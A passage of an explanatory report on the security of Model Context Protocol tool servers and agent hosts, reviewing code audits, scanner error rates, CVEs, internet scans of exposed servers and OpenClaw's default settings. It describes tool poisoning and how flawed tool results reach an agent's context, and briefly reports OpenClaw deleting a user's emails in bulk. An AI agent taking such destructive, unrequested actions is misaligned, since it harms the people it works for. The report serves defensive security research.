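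The guidance also covers a case closer to OX's, in which a separate service starts servers on request. Model Context Protocol maintains that stdio "is not inherently vulnerable", but warns that such a service can turn a flaw in a web page into control of the whole machine. It recommends that these services run the programs in a sandbox, restrict their access to files and require extra authorisation for dangerous commands. These are recommendations to developers, and the kits don't implement them. The project's summary of its security policy likewise states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox" and leaves isolation to whoever deploys the server.

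For now, each application has to provide its own safeguard. OX Security advises developers to let users choose only from trusted commands set up in advance, or to keep user input out of the launch settings entirely. It tells operators to keep these services off the public internet where possible and to run them in a sandbox. If a project has no fixed version, OX recommends keeping user input away from it or disabling it until a patch arrives.

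## Code audits of open-source tool servers

The flaws in Anthropic's servers and in the agent builders that OX examined were found one product at a time, so they reveal little about the thousands of tool servers that nobody had examined individually. Since mid-2025, several teams have tried to audit those servers too by downloading published source code in bulk, searching it with software and checking some of the results by hand.

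### SCAN-MCP

Zha, Li and colleagues published the audit with the most reports, *Agent Smith in Action*, in November 2026. They collected 17,972 candidate projects from GitHub and four marketplaces, then removed dead links, entries without tools and duplicates. They ran a system called SCAN-MCP on the remaining 10,121 servers, which offered 90,200 tools. They collected the projects between April and July 2025, so the code is more than a year old and predates the official registry.

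SCAN-MCP extracts the code behind each tool, along with the functions it calls. A language model then looks for places where outside input could reach a risky operation, such as writing a file or running a command, and fixed rules discard many of the places it flags. For each remaining one, the model drafts a test and predicts its effect. The result, which Zha and colleagues call a report, becomes a confirmed finding only if an analyst runs the test in an isolated virtual machine and sees the predicted effect.

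SCAN-MCP also examines combinations of tools, because tools that look safe individually can be unsafe together when one creates something that another trusts. Of its 27,123 reports, 8,422 concern combinations. Analysts checked 20 of these and confirmed 19. The last tool did not produce the unsafe effect on its own in any of the 19. The system only considers combinations within a single server.

### What 27,123 reports amount to

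To check SCAN-MCP's reports, the researchers randomly sampled 100 servers, balanced by marketplace and programming language. Analysts confirmed 124 of the 150 reports about these servers, or 83%. Applying that rate to the total number of reports gives an invalid estimate of about 22,400 vulnerabilities.

One defect can lead to several reports, for example when several tools call the same unsafe function. Grouping similar reports reduces the total to 25,511, but Zha and colleagues say the number of distinct defects is still unverified.

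The sample also has fewer reports per server than the whole collection (1.5 compared with 2.7), and combinations make up a smaller share of its reports (13% compared with 31%). Servers with at least 50 tools explain part of the gap. They produced 31% of all combination reports but none of those in the sample, so nobody knows whether the 83% applies to them.

The total is also incomplete. When the researchers switched off SCAN-MCP's filters, it produced 519 reports on the same 100 servers, and analysts confirmed 168 of them. The filters had removed 44 real findings along with hundreds of false reports.

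The share of unsafe servers has to be calculated from the number of servers with at least one confirmed finding, because one server can have many reports. Dividing the 27,123 reports by the 10,121 servers gives 268%, and dividing the 124 confirmed findings by the 100 servers sampled gives 124%. For combinations, the 19 confirmed findings were in nine of the 100 servers, or 9%, but with a sample of that size the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 16%. Zha and colleagues describe their totals as risk signals, not estimates of prevalence.

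Even a confirmed finding depends on what the auditors consider a flaw. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of a terminal server with a tool that runs any command it receives, which may be what its users wanted. The paper doesn't classify tools designed to do this as vulnerable.

### Trend Micro's sweep of 19,000 repositories

In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro used AI agents to search more than 19,000 repositories for vulnerabilities and found that very few of the alerts were worth acting on. An agent based on Google's Gemini flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities, and more than 15,000 remained after a second pass meant to remove obvious mistakes. Oliveira and Fiser drew 2,287 of these at random and had another agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, recheck them. It kept 438, which the researchers reviewed by hand.

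The researchers judged 93 of the 438 cases to be exploitable, which is 21% of those cases and 4.1% of the 2,287. In more than half of the 438 cases, the agent had overlooked the context. For instance, it reported that a flaw would let someone write to a database when the server already allowed writing. Another 17% were reports of missing logins, which the researchers had told the agent to ignore.

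Oliveira and Fiser estimate that between 600 and 1,650 repositories contain exploitable vulnerabilities. Their best guess is about 770, which they get by applying the 4.1% to 19,000 repositories. But 4.1% is a share of flagged flaws, so it should be applied to the roughly 15,000 flags, which gives about 610 exploitable flaws. If the last agent wrongly discarded 40% of the real flaws, which the researchers consider possible, the figure rises to about 1,020. Both figures fall within the published range, but both are counts of flaws, and the number of affected repositories would be lower, since the 93 confirmed flaws came from only 68 repositories.

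### Signs of AI-written code

The same researchers tried to find out how much of this code AI had written. In 8.3% of the repositories, GitHub's records showed activity by an AI bot such as Copilot. Developers can also publish AI-written code under their own names, so the researchers looked for stylistic signs of AI, including emoji, decorative boxes and excessive error handling. They estimated that at least 20% of the repositories contained some AI-written code. The share is probably higher now, because bot activity across GitHub rose nearly sixfold between January and October 2025, when their data ends.

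Of the 68 vulnerable repositories, 29 (42.6%) showed traits of AI-written code. Oliveira and Fiser conclude that such code is overrepresented among vulnerable servers. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence. The 20% estimate is deliberately cautious, and some individual traits are much more common than that. For example, half of all the repositories had unused imports. Larger projects are also likely to have both more of these traits and more places for a flaw.

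Only two of the 68 vulnerable repositories showed bot activity, fewer than the five or six that the overall rate would predict. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance. A fair test of whether AI authorship affects security would compare AI-written and human-written servers of similar size and purpose, using the same criteria for both.

### How often scanners are wrong

*MCP Server Security Audit 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) reports a small test of Cisco's open-source mcp-scanner, run in April 2026 on 33 local servers with 433 tools. Cankurt considered six of the scanner's 27 detections genuine, so about 78% were false alarms.

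Eight of the false alarms were supposed prompt injections that turned out to be ordinary notes telling the agent which tool to call first. Descriptions of a tool's purpose, such as taking screenshots in a browser, triggered ten others. One of these descriptions mentioned script code only to explain that the tool removes it. The other three false alarms were plain mistakes.

The 78% figure is uncertain because only one person reviewed the detections, and the write-up describes one of them as a false positive in one place and as genuine in another. The scanner matched patterns in tool descriptions and didn't read the source code, so the result doesn't apply to SCAN-MCP or Trend Micro's agents.

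On the same 100 servers, Zha and colleagues compared several scanners that do read source code. Analysts confirmed 19% of the reports from Semgrep (a general code scanner), 37% of those from Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, and 51% of those from a language model working without SCAN-MCP's other components. SCAN-MCP had the highest confirmation rate, 83%, in a test run by its own developers, but it missed 43 confirmed single-tool flaws that AI-Infra-Guard found.

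Missed flaws are as much of a problem as false alarms. *Unsafe by Flow* (Hou, Zhao and Wang, 2026) tested four existing scanners on 32 known vulnerabilities in MCP software. GitHub's CodeQL found one, Semgrep eight, Snyk Code ten, and MCPScan, which is designed for MCP, eleven. The researchers' own system found 30. General scanners have to identify where outside input enters a program, and developers of tool servers set up these entry points in many different ways.

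Sun and colleagues tested two MCP scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that experts had found clean. Cisco's scanner missed 73.1% of the vulnerable servers and flagged 24.6% of the clean ones. MCPSafetyScanner missed 63.8% and flagged 43.1%. Half the servers in the test were vulnerable. If most servers in ordinary use are clean, alerts will be even less reliable than these figures suggest, and false alarms will outnumber correct ones. A clean result is also weak evidence that a server is safe, since both scanners missed most of the vulnerable servers.

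### Why estimates run from 0.3% to 86%

The first large audit, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, June 2025), covered 1,899 open-source servers. It reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and "tool poisoning", meaning harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description, in 5.5%.

According to the methods section, the researchers scanned only 583 repositories for general vulnerabilities and 83 for tool poisoning, so the 5.5% tool-poisoning rate represents four or five servers. They chose a sample size of 83 to give a margin of error of ten percentage points, which is larger than the result. Cankurt nevertheless cites the 5.5% as a finding about all 1,899 servers.

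*MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) found at least one weakness in 191 of 222 popular Python servers (86%), counting everything its scanners flagged. Nearly half of the 15,962 findings were for missing authorisation or authentication, which is normal on a local server.

*Stars Don't Save You*, a follow-up from Trend Micro (now publishing its research as TrendAI), covers 9,695 servers and reports issues in 5,832 of them, or 60%. Excluding servers whose only problem was a missing login leaves 2,259, or 23% of the total. TrendAI calls these issues confirmed, but most must rest on an AI agent's judgement, because they come from the earlier sweep, in which people reviewed only 438 alerts by hand.

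The lowest figures come from teams that counted only flaws they had demonstrated or carefully reviewed. Hou and colleagues searched 15,452 repositories and confirmed 118 vulnerabilities in 87 servers. Most rejected candidates failed because outside input didn't control the risky operation. Sun and colleagues searched 39,884 repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws.

| Audit | Servers or repositories | Share affected | What counts as affected |
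|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 | At most 0.3% | A previously unknown flaw, confirmed in a running server |
| Hou and colleagues | 15,452 | 0.6% | A flaw confirmed by hand |
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 | 7.2% | An alert from a general code scanner |
| Zha and colleagues | 100 | 9% | A confirmed unsafe combination of tools |
| TrendAI | 9,695 | 23% | An issue found by AI, other than a missing login alone |
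| Kumar and colleagues | 222 | 86% | Any weakness flagged by a scanner |

The first two figures are best read as minimums, because Hou and colleagues reviewed only the highest-risk alerts and Sun and colleagues looked for only a few types of flaw. The last two probably far overstate the share of exploitable servers. At least several servers in every thousand probably have an exploitable flaw, and the true share may be several in every hundred, but the audits don't support a much narrower estimate.

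The share of repositories with flaws is also a poor guide to the risk for users, because it gives an abandoned experiment that may have no users the same weight as a server used by thousands of people. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 MCP projects as low-value or abandoned.

### Flaws in the public record

CVEs avoid some of these problems because they describe specific, reported flaws. In *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, He, Patel and Wang (2026) searched the CVE database for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records from January 2025 to February 2026. They removed duplicates and invalid entries, which left 108, but in 72 of these "MCP" meant something else, such as chip packaging or a Linux driver. They also dropped passing mentions and incomplete records, which left 24 vulnerabilities. Eleven were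 in servers, eight in clients (the software that connects to servers) and five in development kits.

The dataset rates 21 of the 24 flaws as critical or high. Researchers have more reason to report serious flaws, so this share may overstate how severe flaws in MCP software usually are. Some ratings are also disputable. The dataset lists the option-handling flaw in Anthropic's Git server as critical, but the scores in The Hacker News make it high or medium, depending on the version of the scoring system. The dates can't show a trend because many records gave only the year, which is the main reason fourteen entries appear under January 2025.

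Other teams ran similar searches and got quite different totals. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) started with 116 CVE entries, also as of February 2026, and kept 35 that concerned only open-source servers. Adding security advisories and issues from GitHub brought its total to 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Sun and colleagues searched the CVE records and GitHub's advisories, found 146 candidates and kept 63 server vulnerabilities that they could reproduce.

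Sun and colleagues' audit had led to 67 new CVEs by the time they published in May 2026, nearly three times as many as in He and colleagues' dataset. A rising number of CVEs may therefore reflect more auditing rather than worse code.

### Known flaws in complete agent tasks

A flaw in a server, or in a package it depends on, could have no effect when an agent uses the software, because the agent might never reach the faulty code or the host might filter out the result. In October 2026, Ji, Wei and colleagues tested this with 52 known vulnerabilities in 49 open-source projects (*Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*). For each vulnerability, they built an input that met the conditions for the flaw, ran a complete agent task and recorded what happened at every stage.

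In 51 of the 52 cases the flaw had a real effect. It exposed information in 32 cases and changed something outside the program, such as stored data, in 15. (Some cases had several effects.)

The researchers also traced how far each effect travelled. In 32 cases it reached the text that the model reads, where it could influence the agent's next step. In 15 it entered the tool's result but did not reach the model, because the host redacted it or lost it while converting the format. In the remaining four it never appeared in the tool's result.

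The host's filtering is only a partial defence, because a tool may already have done damage, such as changing a file, without leaving any sign in the conversation for the model or the user.

Ji and colleagues chose inputs that would trigger the flaws, so 51 out of 52 is not the chance that an attack would succeed. They didn't estimate how often such inputs occur in normal use. Still, their result is a reason not to dismiss a known flaw merely because an attacker has to reach the software through an agent.

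### Which flaws recur

The audits classify flaws differently, but unintended file access, usually through path traversal, and command or code injection appear near the top of most lists.

| Evidence | Most common types |
|---|---|
| 93 flaws confirmed by Oliveira and Fiser | SQL injection 26%, remote code execution 22.5%, path traversal 19% |
| 24 CVEs in He and colleagues | Command injection 7, path traversal 5, remote code execution 4 |
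| 27,123 reports in Zha and colleagues | Broken access control, including excessive file access, 9,111; injection, including command execution, 8,669 |
| 4,982 issues in TrendAI | No login 2,054, file access 880, denial of service 490, command injection 476 |
| 15,962 findings in Kumar and colleagues | Missing authorisation 30.4%, exposed information 15.9%, missing authentication 15.3% |

The agreement between the first two rows is most informative because those flaws passed a human review and came from different sources. TrendAI's issues come from the same sweep as Oliveira and Fiser's, so they add little independent support. Kumar and colleagues' list looks different mainly because missing access checks dominate it, but they also found path traversal in 82 of their 222 servers.

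Server-side request forgery also recurs. This flaw lets an outsider make the server contact a web address of their choice, which may give them access to systems they could not reach directly. It accounts for 3,067 of SCAN-MCP's reports and 422 of TrendAI's issues.

Findings on SQL injection are less consistent. It was the most common type of flaw Trend Micro confirmed, but He and colleagues' dataset has no category for it. This may be because many database servers let agents write their own queries, as Anthropic's Postgres server did, so developers and researchers may disagree about when this becomes a vulnerability.

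Most of these types result from weak input checks, to which He and colleagues attribute 18 of their 24 vulnerabilities. Developers have known the fixes, such as parameterised queries, for decades.

### Whether popularity predicts security

Users often judge open-source software by its GitHub stars, which work like public bookmarks. TrendAI tested whether stars indicate fewer security issues by comparing the issues it had recorded with data from GitHub and three other directories. The average number of issues per server was nearly the same for servers with no stars and those with 50 or more. It also varied little with how often servers were updated. Servers with no recorded changes of their own had the highest average, but TrendAI attributes this to mirrors and forks that had inherited flaws from the original.

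Servers with verification badges had nearly as many issues on average as those without. Directories use these badges to mark different things, including proof of ownership, popularity and code inspection, so a badge may show only who published a server.

TrendAI's evidence is weaker than its headline suggests. AI agents flagged most of the issues, and their alerts were usually wrong. These false alarms could hide a real difference between popular and obscure servers. The averages also seem to cover only servers with issues. If so, they can't show whether popular servers are more likely to be free of issues.

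Other audits support the more modest claim that popular servers can have serious flaws. Sun and colleagues confirmed one in a project with about 11,000 stars. In Kumar and colleagues' sample, where every server had more than 100 stars, the scanners flagged 86% of servers, but the study had no comparison group of less popular ones.

Stars therefore aren't a safety check, but they give a rough idea of how many people a flaw could affect. TrendAI describes an independent developer, whom no directory had verified, whose servers for office documents and terminal access had up to 1,000 stars each. TrendAI recorded 87 issues across six of the developer's servers.

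## Tool servers left open on the internet

A source-code audit can't show whether anyone is running a server or who can reach it, so several teams have searched the public internet for live MCP servers. In *Exposed by Design* (August 2026), Padilla tested 414 of them and found that 91.8% had no login based on OAuth, a standard that lets users sign in through an existing account and give an app limited access. Some of those servers may have had other protection, and the unprotected ones were not necessarily all dangerous.

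### From one laptop to a public address

A local server needs no login until its developer wants to share it or use it from a second computer. The developer then switches it to HTTP. The server now accepts connections at a network address, so someone has to decide who may connect.

A single setting often determines whether a tool server is open to the internet. The package flyto-core has a web endpoint that requires no login, but by default it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Changing one start-up option opens it to the network, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Flyto-Core package*. A widely used unofficial server for Atlassian's products had a riskier default. Its web mode listened on all network interfaces and required no login, according to Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence*. A home router or company firewall usually blocks connections from outside, but a rented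 cloud machine may have no such barrier.

Hosting platforms also supply the public address. The first example in Cloudflare's *Build a Remote MCP server*, a guide last updated in July 2026, goes live without a login, though Cloudflare suggests adding one later. Cloudflare is open about this and includes "authless" in the template's name. The example server only does arithmetic, so it is safe to leave open, but it becomes dangerous if the owner adds more powerful tools and forgets the login. Other developers have reused the template. *Remote MCP Server on Cloudflare* repeats its instructions, and LangDB's *Building a Remote MCP Server on Cloudflare (Without Auth)* describes a version with extra tools that fetch and analyse websites, still without a login.

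On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and small apps called Spaces, one extra setting turns a Space into a tool server. Hugging Face's *Spaces as MCP servers* explains that anyone can then add a public Space to their own agent with a click. A private Space requires an access token, according to Gradio, the software library these apps use.

A platform can also require a login by default. Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers, puts one login service in front of all of them. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) reached 56 servers there, of which 53 required a login and none was open. Of 20 servers hosted elsewhere, seven were open. The sample is small, and careful developers may be more likely to choose Smithery. The paper also dates the measurements to June 2025, which can't be right because one of the two registries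 Sohail used didn't open until September.

### What Padilla tested

Padilla gathered addresses of possible MCP servers from eleven sources, including GitHub, package registries, MCP directories, public records of web certificates, and search engines for internet-connected machines. A scanner sent each address MCP's standard opening message and kept the servers that answered correctly.

| Run in July 2026 | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers | Rated critical |
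|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 | Not recorded |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 17 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 41 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 35 |

Removing duplicates leaves 640 servers. Padilla fully tested 414 of them. The rest rejected the tests, gave unusable replies or had gone offline.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 exposed services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 eight days later. Censys had started scanning only on 24 April, so much of that increase probably came from finding services that were already online. Earlier counts were far lower. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* found 1,862 exposed servers, and all 119 that Goldberg checked by hand listed their tools to anyone. In Trend Micro's *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, the number without a login or encryption rose from 492 in July 2025 to 1,467 a few months later.

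Padilla verified all 68 reported vulnerabilities by hand. One was a critical SQL injection flaw in a document-search server, which the maintainer has since patched. Another server would fetch any web address a caller supplied, which could have exposed the operator's cloud credentials. The fix limits the tool to approved sites. A third server inserted callers' text into its language model's instructions without separating the two.

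The automated tests flagged many more problems, including possible command injection on 38 servers. Padilla hasn't measured how often such flags are correct, so the figure of 68 is more reliable, though it is the number of flaws, not of vulnerable servers.

### Reporting the flaws

Padilla reported the flaws mainly through GitHub's private advisory system and gave maintainers at least 90 days before publication. If a project had no private channel, Padilla opened a security-labeled issue in its repository. This reaches the maintainer, but anyone can read issues in a public repository, so one that details the flaw could also help an attacker.

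Most of the maintainers were individual developers, and many had no security contact. Some released a fix within a day, while others didn't reply for weeks or had abandoned projects whose servers were still running. At Padilla's last count, only 19 advisories were public, and another batch was due in October 2026.

### What a missing OAuth login means

Padilla found no OAuth on 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) and later calls these "unauthenticated servers". But some of them used other credentials, such as a fixed token or an API key. In the 21 July run, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential. The other runs have no such count. Fixed tokens have weaknesses, and Padilla found some that were predictable or empty, but a long random key can be adequate for a server with one user.

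The choice of servers also raises the 91.8% figure. Padilla excluded servers that required a login when the scanner first connected, which would remove many with a working OAuth login. The result therefore describes servers that accepted the scanner's first connection without a login, not remote MCP servers in general.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, counted servers with logins as well as those without. They took 28,715 candidates from the search engines Shodan and FOFA and confirmed 7,973 live servers. About 41% required no login and were open to anyone, 29% used a fixed token or API key, and 30% used OAuth.

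Their sample also has gaps, because the search engines can miss servers behind delivery networks such as Cloudflare's, which stand between a website and its visitors. Sohail found 65 of 76 reachable servers on Cloudflare's network, so the gap could be large. A random sample from the official registry avoids this problem but covers only servers that somebody chose to list. Wang, Zhu and colleagues drew such a sample of 1,000 addresses for *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) and contacted them in October 2026. Of these, 626 gave a valid MCP reply without a login, and 292 required a login.

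| Survey | Sample | Open share | What "open" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers from two search engines | 41% | Tools available without a login |
| Padilla, 21 July | 464 servers from eleven sources | 23% | Tools usable without any credential |
| Wang and colleagues, October | 1,000 addresses from the official registry | 63% | A valid reply to an opening message |
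| Sohail | 76 reachable servers from two registries | 9% | Tools listed without a login |

The highest figure comes from the weakest test, because a server can answer an opening message, or even list its tools, and still refuse to run them for an unauthenticated user. Sohail's figure is low mostly because Smithery makes up a large share of the sample.

A completely open server may do no harm if, for example, it only searches public documentation. Requiring a login would inconvenience users, and its only benefit would be to limit the operator's computing bill. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one, which its owner had meant for internal use, gave access to more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

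The danger of an exposed server depends on what it can reach. A server connected to a customer database usually stores the database password and uses it for every request. An outsider who can call the server therefore doesn't need the password, and their request looks ordinary to the database. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* estimates that about 70% of exposed servers list their tools to anyone, 42% return real data and 10% expose a sensitive system. Wiz sells cloud security and doesn't say how many servers it tested, but the 10% figure is more useful for judging danger than any count of servers without logins. An operator can reduce the danger by adding a login or restricting the server's database account.

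Wiz partly blames old software, because nearly all the exposed servers it found used MCP's 2024 version, which had no login mechanism. Censys found 8.3% of servers on that version and 89.4% on the March 2025 one. Client and server agree on a version when they connect, so the results may differ because the scanners asked for different versions. When Wang and colleagues asked for the November 2025 version, most servers that replied used it, so the version recorded in a scan is poor evidence of a server's age.

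An OAuth login doesn't guarantee security either. Zhou and colleagues fully tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. In 114 of them, the login service let an unknown app register any return address, which could let an attacker take over a user's session after tricking the user into approving a login. Restricting the permitted addresses fixes this flaw. The 119 servers weren't a random sample, and the researchers had to leave out 316 with strict company access controls. The team's reports led to nine CVEs.

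### The 687 tools that offer to run commands

On the 640 confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that were listed as able to run commands and had no access controls. If such a tool works, an outsider can use it to run commands without finding a coding flaw. The harm could still be limited if the server runs in a sandbox with nothing valuable inside.

The count relies, however, on tools' names and descriptions, which don't prove that a tool works. Censys never ran the tools it found, and it warns that some may be dummies or may ask for a credential when called. One server appeared to offer a company's production settings and API keys, but Censys concluded it was probably a decoy for attackers or a test.

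Padilla and Censys both reported a count of 687, and the match is unexplained. Censys counted 687 services offering "system control" among its 12,520, but only about 90 with tools named "run_command" or something similar. Padilla counted tools rather than services, in a sample about a twentieth the size. Both counts could be right, but Padilla's needs an independent check. The number of servers rated critical, between 17 and 41 in each run that recorded it, is a more cautious guide. Padilla describes these as servers offering command execution without a login, although the rating also draws on tools' names.

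### Servers that disappear within days

Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing three days later. Padilla attributes this to temporary deployments, such as previews of unfinished work, automated tests and servers on developers' laptops. Some may have closed for good, while others may have been restarting or had moved to a new address. The data don't show whether a missing server had closed or its owner had secured it with a login, because the scanner confirmed only servers that answered without one.

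Part of the drop may come from the scanner. Between 18 and 21 July the number of confirmed servers more than tripled, while the number of candidates rose by only 13%. On 24 July the scanner found only 25 servers that were not in the previous run. If servers were being replaced as fast as they disappeared, it should have found many more new ones. A scan that reached fewer servers would explain both results.

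Other studies found slower turnover. When Wang and colleagues contacted the same 1,000 addresses a month later, the number they couldn't reach had risen from 40 to 119. A failure at a single host accounted for 47 of those, and six addresses that had been unreachable in October responded again. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,869 servers hosted on Smithery and found that the working share fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks, mainly because of failed deployments. Both studies used servers listed for others to use, whereas Padilla's sources also include private experiments, so the 41.6% shouldn't be read as a general rate for MCP servers.

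Padilla also treats the turnover as a sign that developers skip security reviews. This is weak evidence, because an afternoon's trial may not need a review, and even a server that stays up for years may never get one. The servers rated critical were more likely to stay online, with only nine of 41 missing on 24 July. When one does go offline, its operator may be impossible to reach by the time a report is ready, and the same faulty code can return at another address.

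### The limits of testing other people's servers

In Padilla's study, one person designed the tests, ran the scans and judged the results. Padilla acknowledges the risk of confirmation bias and has published the tools so that others can repeat the work. Repeating it exactly would be difficult because many of the servers are gone.

Ethical constraints also limit what such a study can establish. Padilla did not bypass logins, ran no tests meant to overload a server and stopped once a flaw was confirmed. Padilla confirmed the SQL injection flaw by making the server return extra records, but neither read nor kept them. Zhou and colleagues used their own accounts and didn't take over anyone else's. Wiz went further by calling tools that returned real business data and, on a few servers, temporary cloud credentials. It did not try tools that could change or delete records, so it can't confirm that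 all of those tools work.

Even a light scan imposes on people who never agreed to it. Wang and colleagues ran no tools, but they admit that their requests carried no contact address, so an operator who noticed the traffic had no easy way to ask them to stop.

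## OpenClaw's default settings and security advisories

Scans for tool servers miss the hosts that use them, and an intruder who controls a host may gain access to every tool and account connected to it. OpenClaw is the best-documented example of such a host. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend experiment in 2025, and within months it was one of the most popular open-source agents. By the end of January 2026, outsiders could reach more than 20,000 copies over the internet. Security companies disagreed about whether the project's defaults or its users were responsible for the exposure.

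### From WhatsApp relay to personal assistant

The project began as a relay for WhatsApp messages. Willison (2026) traced its names through the code history: warelay in November 2025, Clawdis from 3 December, Clawdbot from 4 January 2026, Moltbot from 27 January and OpenClaw from 30 January. Steinberger dropped the name Clawdbot after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*.

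OpenClaw's popularity took off in the last week of January, when Censys saw the number of exposed copies rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000. Fortune (2026) linked a 14% one-day jump in Cloudflare's share price to the agent, because people used Cloudflare's network to connect to it securely. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 2,151 commits (recorded changes to the code) in December 2025 and 16,832 in May 2026. In March alone, contributors opened 16,859 pull requests (proposed changes), more than 500 a day for the maintainers to consider. The maintainers welcomed AI-written contributions in the project's README.

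### What the gateway can do

OpenClaw's control service, the gateway, runs continuously in the background and connects the user's chat apps, the language model and the tools. A user can send a WhatsApp message from a phone, and the agent does the work on the computer where the gateway runs. According to Clawdbot's README, the agent could run commands, edit files, control a browser and schedule tasks. Through a paired phone or Mac, it could also use the camera, record the screen and look up the user's location.

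When only the owner was talking to the agent, its tools ran directly on the computer with full access. Owners could sandbox group chats, but they had to switch that on themselves.

According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, anyone who has the gateway's shared token or password is a full operator, and the owner can't issue a version with fewer permissions. OpenClaw also stores its access tokens for other services in plain text and advises users to treat backups of its settings folder as credentials.

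Sources disagree on whether the owner has to approve commands by default. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)* (2026), which checks one security company's claims against the code, lists human confirmation among the default protections. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, commands on a trusted computer with one operator run without approval prompts unless the owner tightens the settings, and the project calls this intentional. The documentation is the better authority, at least for current versions, and it is consistent with the early README's mention of "full access".

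An agent with this much access can cause damage even without an intruder. Palazzolo, in *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use*, reports that OpenClaw started deleting a Meta alignment director's emails in bulk.

### The early defaults

On an ordinary computer, the gateway by default accepted connections only from the same machine. Clawdbot's *Gateway (daemon) runbook* (2025) gives the gateway's address as 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses for itself and other machines can't reach. A mirror of the code history dates that line to 9 December 2025, seven weeks before the surge in popularity. Login was optional, since owners could set a token but the gateway still did not require one in early January.

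SecurityScorecard, which published one of the most widely quoted exposure counts, wrote in February that OpenClaw accepts connections on all network interfaces "out of the box". A check against the code showed that this was true of the Docker setup but not of the ordinary installation. Docker runs software in containers, which have their own internal network. If the gateway accepted only local connections inside a container, even a browser on the same computer couldn't reach it, so OpenClaw's Docker script sets it to accept connections on all interfaces.

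Strangers are most likely to reach that container on a rented server with a public address. The server's firewall may not stop them, because OpenClaw now warns that traffic to a container can bypass some ordinary firewall rules. However, the Docker setup has generated a login token since 2 January 2026, according to dated installation instructions from OpenClaw (2026). The Docker setup therefore defaulted to broad network access with a login, while the ordinary installation defaulted to local access with an optional login.

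Before the release described in OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), a bot could by default accept chat messages from anyone if its owner had not listed approved senders. This was a particular risk on Telegram, where people can find bots they have never used. A stranger who found one might have been able to give instructions to an agent with access to the owner's files, and an internet scan would not have detected the problem. Since that release, unknown senders get a pairing code, and the agent ignores their messages until the owner approves them.

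### Servers, proxies and copied guides

An assistant meant to answer at any hour is more useful on a server than on a laptop that goes to sleep. The early README called a small Linux server "perfectly fine" and recommended connecting to it through an encrypted tunnel or Tailscale, a private network service. The release notes for version 2026.1.29, published on 30 January, list new guides for DigitalOcean, Render, Oracle Cloud and Google Cloud, plus one-click deployment on Northflank (OpenClaw, 2026).

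Some owners put the gateway behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives web traffic and passes it on. This could expose the gateway even if the owner kept its local-only setting. When the proxy runs on the same machine, requests from the internet reach the gateway as local connections, so code that trusts local connections may trust those requests too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes such a flaw in OpenClaw's connector for BlueBubbles, which links OpenClaw to iMessage. The connector did not require its password for requests that appeared local. Current versions of the gateway reject traffic from a local proxy unless the owner has configured it as trusted.

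Guides from other companies also repeated loose settings. Remote OpenClaw says the gateway listens on all interfaces by default and advises readers to leave it that way. The quick start from E2B, which hosts sandboxes for agents, keeps a token but widens network access and turns off approval for new devices. OpenClaw has since made that last setting ineffective. OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw Docker Startup Failure* (2026) attributes a wave of failed installations in February to the mismatch between safer defaults and older guides. In those cases, the new version would not start with the old settings.

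There is only indirect evidence that copied guides caused much of the exposure. SecurityScorecard found that exposed OpenClaw instances were concentrated at a few hosting companies, with 45% on Alibaba Cloud. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports this as a sign that people were reusing insecure setups at scale. The concentration could also arise because people who want an always-on agent rent from the same few companies, and because scans rarely find laptops behind home routers. A better test would compare the settings of exposed instances with those in specific guides.

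### Counts of exposed installations

On 31 January, Censys found 21,639 gateway control pages titled Clawdbot or Moltbot. An owner uses this page to chat with the agent and change its settings. Censys did not search for the name OpenClaw, which was one day old, so it missed the newest installations.

The security company Bitsight observed a total of more than 30,000 OpenClaw installations between 27 January and 8 February, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. SecurityScorecard identified installations by their icons, web certificates and domain names, and found 40,214 of them at 28,663 network addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. There are fewer addresses than installations because one address can host several installations.

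| Date in 2026 | Installations | Counted by | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Control pages with one of the two older names |
| 27 January to 8 February | Over 30,000 | Bitsight | Everything observed during the period |
| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Matches by icon, certificate or domain |
| February | Over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | The total on a continually updated dashboard |
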